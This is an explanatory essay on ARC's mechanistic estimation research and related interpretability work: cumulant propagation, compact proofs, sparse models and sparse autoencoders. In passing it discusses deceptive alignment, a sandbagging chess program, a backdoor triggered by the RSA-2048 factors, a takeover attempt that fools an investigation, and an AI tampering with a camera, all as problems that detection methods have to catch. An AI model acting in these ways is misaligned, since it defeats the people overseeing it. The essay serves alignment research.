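ARC judges its methods by comparing them with random sampling. If we run a network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimation algorithm that can do at least as well. For any setting of the weights, there is an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights itself, that lets the algorithm meet three requirements:

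1. It takes no longer than the 1/ε² runs would, up to a constant factor.
2. Its expected squared error is no larger than that of sampling.
3. It is mechanistic.

As it stands, this is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a remainder. The algorithm has to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen context, and there are too many contexts for an explanation to list all the answers.

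ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Mike Winer, a researcher there, gives a rule of thumb in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which is that you should never assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose a crude analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs we try, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no other information has to give 100/2ⁿ, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for the inputs we haven't tried.

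The rule makes sense, though it looks perverse, because a deceptively aligned model's good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to everything else it does. Winer applies the rule to the parts of a network too. If two neurons were active together on a hundred samples, the algorithm is not allowed to extrapolate that they usually are, and has to identify the cause instead.

ARC expects that whenever a computation behaves very differently from what a rough calculation suggests, some structure in the computation is responsible. This is the no-coincidence principle. It grew out of a question, which ARC credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, about why mathematicians sometimes believe that an unproved statement is probably true. Often they have a rough argument that it would be an incredible coincidence if the statement were false.

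For example, a logic circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 only 49% of the time when it should do so half the time. About 10,000 random tests would reveal the difference. Chance can't explain a gap that large across 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Perhaps several parts of the circuit use the same bits, so their outputs are correlated. Or perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, so there are only 1,024 distinct cases, and slightly fewer than half of them happen to give 1. In that case, the explanation only has to identify the ten bits, and the algorithm can check the cases itself.

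For a circuit of that second sort, the algorithm would be only slightly more accurate than sampling, so ARC doesn't claim that mechanistic estimates can always be much more accurate. It hopes that an algorithm that does at least as well as sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

### From one neuron to a whole network

The simplest mechanistic estimate is for a single neuron. The neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, to get z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It then outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation

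s = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

and the average output is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dz = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s

If the weights are 3 and 4, then s is 5 and the average output is about 2. We calculated this average from the weights alone. We would need to run the neuron about 21,000 times to measure it to within about 1% by sampling.

This works for every neuron in the first layer. Deeper layers are harder, because their inputs are no longer independent or normal. Suppose two neurons receive the same input x and output a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and a third neuron outputs ReLU(a − b). If we treat a and b as independent, we get a standard deviation of 0.83 for a − b and an estimate of 0.33 for the third neuron. But a and b are never both positive, so their covariance is −0.16. Once we include it, the standard deviation is 1 and the estimate is 0.40, which is correct.

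Covariances are not always enough to calculate the average output correctly. If the third neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1) instead, its average output is 0.167. If we use the correct mean and variance of a + b − 1 but assume it is normally distributed, we get 0.153. The estimate is wrong because a + b is the absolute value of x, which has a lopsided distribution, and the mean and variance don't capture that.

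Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and relationships among three neurons at once. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero. In a wide layer with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its distribution is close to normal and its higher cumulants are small.

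Cumulant propagation, which ARC first proposed in 2022, works through a network one layer at a time:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input.
2. When the network multiplies by a matrix of weights, calculate the new cumulants exactly from the old ones.
3. When it applies the nonlinear function, approximate that function by a polynomial and use this to estimate the new cumulants, up to some maximum order K.
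4. At the last layer, report the first-order cumulants, which are the average outputs.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this into an algorithm that beats sampling. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the kind of plain network just described.) They had to make two corrections, the first for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. These are much larger than the others, so the usual approximation fails for them. The second correction tracks one extra number when K is odd. The squared error then falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width, whereas without the corrections the error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

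### Results for random networks

For a network of width n, one run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time of order n/ε², so its advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. The proof applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinear functions, and only when the required squared error is as small as about 1/n². It also bounds only the average error over networks with random weights, so the error for any particular network could be larger.

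The experiments used ReLU networks of width up to 256. With four hidden layers, the algorithm in some cases reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events. They changed the last hidden layer so that each neuron output 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a combination of small probabilities. Their algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 sample runs. Sampling that many times is worse than always guessing zero once the probability drops below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, or about two in a million. It kept beating the alternatives until the probabilities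 were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

A bound on rare behaviour would need this sort of improvement, but these events are unusually easy to estimate. Each one is the tail of a nearly normal distribution, so we can extrapolate from the middle. A trained network might have a dangerous behaviour with a separate mechanism, which we couldn't predict from the rest of the distribution.

The method also becomes less accurate with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, so when K is 4, doubling the depth could multiply the squared error by sixteen. This may matter less for large networks than the experiments suggest. GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so L/n was 1/128, compared with 1/64 for the four-layer test networks. But frontier models aren't plain MLPs, and the running time grows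 quickly with K. Even on small networks, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in wall-clock time, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

ARC has since invited others to improve on its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes and explains that existing methods break down as depth grows. The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used random networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But one August entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined a form of covariance propagation, weighted at 75%, with sampling, weighted at 25%, and did better than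 either method alone. Sampling therefore still helped at that depth, though someone may find a better algorithm that doesn't use it.

### Training on the estimate

A mechanistic estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so developers could run gradient descent on it. ARC calls this mechanistic training. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing something so harmful that we assign it a loss of a billion. This adds 1 to the model's average loss. If we train on a million random examples, there is a 99.9% chance that we never see the event, in which case ordinary gradient descent does nothing to prevent it. A good mechanistic estimate would include the event's contribution to the average loss, so training on the estimate would make the event less likely even if it had never happened.

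The demonstrations so far are small. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues trained small models this way in 2022, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, using a method that relied mainly on means and covariances. Wu and colleagues also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using estimates of the loss instead of examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this is because the estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and training soon makes the network non-random.

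### What changes when a network is trained

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the cumulants above the first few orders are small, but gradient descent can make almost any cumulant large if doing so lowers the loss.

Suppose ten neurons in a trained network are each active half the time, and any nine of them are independent, but the number of active neurons is always even. Their cumulants up to the ninth order are the same as those of ten independent neurons, and only the tenth-order cumulant differs. If a later part of the network responds whenever the number is even, it will always respond, but an estimate that stops at the ninth order will predict that it responds half the time. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, which is too many for an algorithm to check, so it needs information about which group matters.

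ARC calls such information "advice" and plans to update it at each gradient step throughout training, so that it records new structure as it forms. ARC compares this to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the results above supply part of the base case. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice, which ARC doesn't have yet.

One idea is that the advice could describe a more structured probability distribution, from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The algorithm could then treat a trained network much as it now treats a random one. Describing such a distribution amounts to compressing the weights, and Winer gives AlphaZero as an example. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games, so a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce all its weights. But running that program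 means repeating the training, which is far too slow. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

ARC admits its compression idea doesn't quite work as stated, and Winer calls many of the thoughts in this area half-baked. He writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

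By late 2025, ARC had got as far as a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which gradient descent trains only the weights after that layer. ARC believes the advice for this network, which consists of the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates it, can be learned alongside the weights. To turn these coefficients into an estimate, the algorithm has to add up an infinite series, which ARC could do only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

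ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks, as test cases. According to 4o4-ai's summary of it, the largest network trained in the normal way that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. In August 2026, Christiano commented that "we can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. In mid-November, the newest post on ARC's website was still Winer's overview from June.

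### Christiano's two bets

Christiano thinks the plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so explaining a neural network shouldn't take much more computing power than training it. ARC would accept an explanation that took as much computing power to find as the network took to train, which would double what developers spend on computing.

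The case for betting that explanations exist comes from mathematics and physics. Suppose simulated billiard balls gather at one side of the table, or a search algorithm we expected to work 1% of the time works 99% of the time. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the behaviour well enough for their calculations to match the results. Neural networks are the exception, because we can measure how often a language model solves some type of mathematics problem but can't calculate the rate from its weights. Christiano believes this is only because the models are so much bigger than anything mathematicians have tried to explain.

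The Hadamard conjecture is one awkward case for this principle. It states that for every size divisible by four there is a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, reports in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, yet researchers at ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has noticed. One conjecture isn't strong evidence against a principle with so many examples in its favour, but Matolcsi finds it an odd thing for an alignment plan to depend on.

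The bet on finding explanations is much riskier, and Christiano gives it less than even odds. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified this step as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive reason to think it possible. Christiano again argues from history. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand, so if gradient descent can find more complex phenomena, perhaps it can also find the explanations.

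History supports this bet less than the other one. People usually find explanations eventually, but mathematicians have often taken decades to explain a pattern they noticed in an afternoon. If the ratio were similar for neural networks, explanations would exist but take too long to find.

If both bets paid off, the resulting explanations would seem strange to people. A commenter on Christiano's post asked how ARC could tell that a chess program had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that the word "trying" would never appear in the output, but the estimated probability of the program winning a given game would be lower in games where it wasn't trying. Similarly, the estimated probability that an investigation of some incident would uncover something terrible would jump when a model began an attempt to take over. It would not jump if the model could also fool the investigation,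 a problem that Christiano says would need further work.

### Hardness results

No fast algorithm is likely to explain every possible network. We can build a network that encodes a logical formula, so that it outputs 1 for inputs that satisfy the formula and 0 for all others. Deciding whether it ever outputs 1 is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe that no efficient method always works. If explanations must be proofs, some networks probably have no short explanation either, because most theorists also doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

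These results count against a guarantee that covers all networks and all inputs. They don't contradict the matching sampling principle, which only requires an error as small as sampling's. If a formula has 100 variables and exactly one solution, a random input satisfies it with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Sampling would estimate this probability as zero, and the principle allows the mechanistic algorithm to do the same. An algorithm could therefore match sampling everywhere and still miss the rare behaviour that people want to rule out. ARC's hope that the algorithm would do much better on trained networks is a separate claim about the networks that training produces.

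Hubinger's example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 is a case of this kind. An excellent estimator could correctly conclude that the factors will practically never appear in inputs the developers know how to generate. The model would pass but still be dangerous to anyone who later found the factors.

Cryptography poses a more direct problem. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs, is possible. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of them a scrambled copy came from. Winer points out that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

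ARC wants to watch training in large part because an observer who sees the structure form doesn't need to recover it from the scrambled result. Nobody has shown whether gradient descent scrambles networks in anything like this way, but a network with hidden aims might have an incentive to make itself hard to read.

A method that relies on watching training is hard to apply to a model that has already been trained. Matolcsi considers a case in which ARC finishes its method and takes it to a company still building on a base model from years earlier. The company might have to train a new model from scratch. So if the theory is finished just before AGI, it may be too late to explain the models that matter.

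### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to think the full plan had almost no chance of success. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that he couldn't answer when outsiders asked what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, or what kind of object such an argument is. His main objections concern what ARC should be trying to explain.

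Some facts about a network can't be explained by looking only inside it. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words occurred together in its training data, and explaining why they did would require American history. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and thinks we should take them as given when we explain a network. But then we might also take as given that "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to", and fail to detect a model that was only pretending.

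Drawing the line elsewhere creates a problem with the computing budget. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search for the best explanation of its behaviour might use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached anything to do with deception. Matolcsi thinks that ARC has to specify what is worth explaining, and that it had no idea how to do so.

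A related difficulty is that many good explanations refer to goals. We expect to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and want to keep the shelves full, and we don't need to know how they do it. Now suppose an AI is assigned to guard a diamond, and we say the diamond always appears on camera because the AI is competent and wants it to appear there. That explanation would be just as good if the AI had tampered with the camera.

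In 2025, an ARC researcher conceded in reply that any realistic alignment application would raise the question of empirical regularities. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer under the same post. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent. It would calculate how much the program's chances fall when it loses its queen, rather than accept this as a brute fact. There would be no need to choose what to explain, since one explanation about as large as the network would cover all its learned structure. The estimation algorithm would handle any detail without structure, and could work out more of it given more time.

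Empirical regularities would come only from data from the outside world, and ARC would prefer the simplest facts that account for the model's performance, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should be for something simpler that explains it. Winer adds that learning about the world from samples is safe because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimized to look good to us.

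This answer is much clearer than the one Matolcsi could give while at ARC, and it makes the programme easier to test. If ARC can't explain a small network that performs a precisely defined task, the messiness of the world can no longer account for the failure. But most of the answer is still a plan. ARC would need to decide which facts about the data to include, which raises a version of the budget problem again, and Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data. The answer also doesn't remove the danger in explanations that refer to goals. The 2026 reply concedes that when a model delegates work to another AI, ARC's method doesn't guarantee that the new system will be aligned.

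Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. That would change his mind, and he would have some hope that the method could be extended to realistic models.

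## Experiments on small models, and whether the findings hold in large ones

Nobody has a general method for explaining small networks, but researchers have explained a few by hand. The most famous is the transformer from the opening section that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this one-layer network, which has roughly 225,000 weights, to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

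From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned:

1. It turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It adds the angles of the two numbers with the formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
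4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The last step matters because a single frequency barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong one, which scores 0.998. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than the intact network. They also replaced the network's outputs with the formula, fitted with one coefficient per frequency, and the loss fell to a fifth of its original value.

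The explanation also accounts for the sudden improvement. The circuit for addition grew gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low, and the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. A measure based on the five frequencies improved smoothly well before the jump. A similar measure could warn developers of the abrupt changes in behaviour that worry Kosoy, but Nanda and colleagues could build this one only because they already knew the algorithm.

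Later work showed that this explanation had left much open. With different training settings, similar networks learn a different algorithm, called the "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks that learned other kinds of multiplication table. These networks used a related algorithm, but the components each one learned varied with the random seed. As Levine notes, we still discover those components only after training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theory of how Fourier features emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks. Even for a task as simple as addition, this theory came three years after Nanda and colleagues explained their trained network.

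### Proving that an explanation is right

An explanation of a network can pass several experiments and still miss something. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. We can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. If we understand the network, we should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less calculation.

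Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to attend far more to larger numbers and to copy whatever they attended to. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the roughly 17 million possible inputs.

| Proof | Knowledge it uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
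| Cubic | The network relies on a single token | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first step shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof only by a factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points.

Small errors with no pattern make the bounds worse. How much attention the network pays to each number depends on a product of four matrices. One simple component of this product is about 620 times larger than the next and almost entirely determines the attention, but the rest isn't exactly zero. Approximating each matrix separately saves time, but the proof must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way, which makes the bound trivial. In reality the errors mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect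 that there is often no short, human-readable reason why.

In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Jason Gross explained that multiplying such matrices together would be feasible even in a large model. The nonlinear steps between them are the difficulty, because a proof has to consider all the ways these steps might interact, and this can take as much computation as running the model on every input.

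The transformers in the table have no MLP layers, which are where most of those nonlinear steps happen. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains one such layer in a network trained on modular addition. The network was one of the most closely studied in the field, but earlier researchers had described only what went into this layer and what came out, and they knew the connection only from trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so that together the neurons approximate an integral. This explanation let them prove an upper bound on the layer's relative error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%. They also found that most neurons carry a second, weaker frequency, which helps with pairs of numbers that the pizza algorithm handles badly.

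People had to write each of these proofs by hand, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores how to automate them. It uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of all layers with one short list of features. If the features barely affect one another, a proof can cover them separately, without going through every input. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, this approach gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

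Gross thinks researchers could prove what they can about the structured parts of a network and estimate the noise statistically. This is close to ARC's approach, and ARC funded the original work on compact proofs. Gross also points out that the proofs divide inputs into cases, so a proof could give dangerous cases extra weight. But even the 95.3% bound allows the network to fail on nearly one input in twenty. A bound on rare catastrophes would have to be millions of times tighter and apply to a network millions of times larger.

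### Networks trained to be legible

Developers could also train networks to be easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training update, they set all but the largest weights to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, which made it hard for a neuron to take part in many unrelated computations.

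They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

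Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to make a mistake. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Alignment researchers would like to use explanations in this way, studying one network to predict how others will fail on unusual inputs.

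The drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier, and they haven't been able to keep models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" and says his team accepts the downside of having to train new models because it makes the circuits clean.

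Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for their circuits in larger systems. The other is to train a sparse model on only a narrow subject, such as deception, alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which then switched from double to single marks.

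Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced most of the main result but found a serious problem with the search for circuits. Drori tested the search on the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "when" if it mentions a woman and "is" if it mentions a man. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for a sensible task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10. There was no reason for the model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled one by deleting the right combination of other parts.

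A second experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every sentence used for the search, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the first name, or by looking at the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it couldn't have been relying on the second method. Many of the circuits fitted the original sentences but were wrong nearly every time on the same-sex ones, so anyone who used one of them to explain the model would have predicted its behavior there incorrectly.

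Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. Drori also set the deleted parts to zero instead of their average, which may have made things worse. A commenter who works on a different method had seen similar failures and recommended deleting random or deliberately awkward combinations of parts, so that the errors can't cancel out.

Results since then have been mixed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons on 16 story prompts. On average, the circuits reproduced the full model's prediction almost exactly, and removing them typically cut the probability of the predicted word to about an eighth. For some prompts, however, the word remained likely without the circuit because other pathways also supported it. Someone who removed a circuit for a dangerous behaviour could therefore be wrong to assume that the behaviour had gone. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted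 and How It Is Compared* (2026) extended sparse training to models with 416 million weights, though with at most 90% of them set to zero. The main difficulty is that claims about a circuit depend on what is extracted and how it is compared.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of circuits, asking when each one matters. They deleted a weight, had a language model write a short rule describing where predictions changed, and tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of Drori's model and 0.4% in another dense model. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule. Sparse training helps,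 but most nonzero weights in these models still have no simple description of this kind.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the more hopeful claim that larger models separate human concepts more cleanly if developers build them to be interpretable. But the company measured its own models, and knowing that a model separates concepts isn't enough to explain how it uses them.

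### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked in large models for mechanisms they first understood in small ones. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described a circuit for continuing repeated text, in transformers with only two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose an article mentions "Professor Okonkwo" and later repeats "Professor". An attention head in the first layer has already labelled "Okonkwo" as coming after "Professor". At the second "Professor", a head in the next layer, called the induction head, attends to the token with that label and makes "Okonkwo" more likely to come next. It works even if the name never appeared in training.

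If large models also have induction heads, some of their heads should do the same thing on random sequences, which offer no other basis for prediction. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, checked 34 models with up to 13 billion weights and found such heads at every size. The heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues showed by intervening that the heads caused most of this improvement, but for the large models they had only correlational evidence.

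The correlation was a poor guide to what induction heads do in larger models. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which represent the task that a series of examples illustrates. Removing the function vector heads damaged a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt more than removing the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many of the function vector heads had started out as induction heads and changed during training. Researchers who relied on small models would therefore have correctly predicted that large ones contain induction heads, but would have overestimated their importance.

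Gross and colleagues mention a proof by Nichani and colleagues that gradient descent will create induction heads in a much simplified two-layer transformer. This is one of the few cases where a proof, and not only inspection of the trained model, shows which mechanism training selects.

### Fourier features in language models

It wasn't obvious that anything from the modular-addition network would carry over to language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around at 113. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark tested three open models with six to eight billion weights on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number partly as points on circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and partly as a position along a line, which together form a kind of helix. When they replaced a model's internal representation of a number with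 the closest helix, the model could still do much of the addition. They proposed that the models add by rotation, roughly as the small network does.

The periods differ from the small network's, which makes sense because numbers are usually written in base ten, and a circle with period 10 represents the last digit. In the small network, all the frequencies worked equally well, so which ones it learned depended on the random seed.

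But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't identify the exact operation by which the neurons combine two helices into the helix for the sum. That operation was most of the explanation of the small network. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in similar models differently, as a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Both descriptions could be partly right, because a neuron that responds to every tenth number implements a heuristic, and its response is also a crude wave with period 10.

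Another experiment from 2024 shows how studying a small model can mislead researchers. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained language model adds using slow waves, which give the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves, which help to get the digits exactly right. When they trained the same kind of model on addition alone, it learned only the slow waves and was less accurate. Giving it number representations from a pretrained model improved its accuracy. Someone who had studied only the specialised model would have missed the fast waves, which the pretrained model learned from the rest of its training data.

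### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

The longest chain from a toy model to practical use began with a puzzle about real networks, in which single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built the toy model from the opening section to test whether this could happen. It squeezes m features into n dimensions with a matrix W and tries to recover them as

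ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the strengths of the features and b is a list of adjustments. When five features form a pentagon in a plane, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If two neighbours are active at once, each reads as 1.31 instead of 1, because cos 72° is 0.31. This interference does little harm as long as features are rarely active together.

Levine explains that many dimensions leave room for so many features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If only s out of m features are active at a time, a constant multiple of s × log(m/s) dimensions is enough to recover them all exactly. For a hundred active features out of a million, s × log(m/s) is around 900.

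The theorem assumes that we know the directions, but for a trained network we have to discover them. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large dictionary of directions, Φ, and describing each activation y as a combination of a few of them. It does so by minimising

‖y − Φx‖² + λ Σ|xᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the description, and the second penalises long descriptions. Theorems guarantee the right dictionary if few features are active and their combinations are varied enough. Levine points out that real activations break these conditions, because their features tend to occur together. A sparse autoencoder might therefore find the features the network uses, or merely a convenient set of coordinates.

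Sparse autoencoders scaled surprisingly well. Anthropic's researchers applied them to a one-layer transformer in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. They extracted millions of features from the larger model, including some for code errors and for flattery. When they turned up the flattery feature, the model praised its user extravagantly. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 the same year.

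In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. The team compared them with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request that did not appear in the training data. A probe is a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to labelled examples, and researchers had used probes for years before anyone proposed the superposition toy model. The probes were almost perfect, even on the new types of request, where classifiers that used a few of the autoencoder's features did noticeably worse. New autoencoders trained on conversations closed only about half the gap, and the team decided to give this line of research lower priority. Around the same time, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two methods on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders.

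Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that these tests used sparse autoencoders for the wrong job. You can train a probe only if you know what you are looking for and have examples of it. A sparse autoencoder requires neither, so its proper use is to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for.

This is a fair point, and unknown dangers worry alignment researchers most, but it doesn't entirely answer DeepMind's result. A simple probe could read harmful intent from the activations, so the concept was clearly present there, yet the autoencoder's features represented it poorly. The same could happen with a concept we don't know about, so we can't assume that searching the features would reveal it.

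Researchers have since tried to improve sparse autoencoders or replace them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a version whose features summarise a whole turn of a conversation. Other researchers break up the weights instead of the activations, or use cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a network's computations and are the basis for the attribution graphs in the next section. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* warns, based on a toy model whose true circuit is known, that a transcoder can describe a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. This description gives the right outputs but hides how the network reached them.

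Researchers explain on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that features pass information through the same limited number of dimensions, so the connections between them are in superposition too. Two features that never interact in practice can therefore appear strongly connected, even if the features themselves are perfect. The dictionary of features may also be unnecessary in some cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with a sparse autoencoder's features. This weakens one of the main reasons for building the dictionaries, though it doesn't refute superposition.

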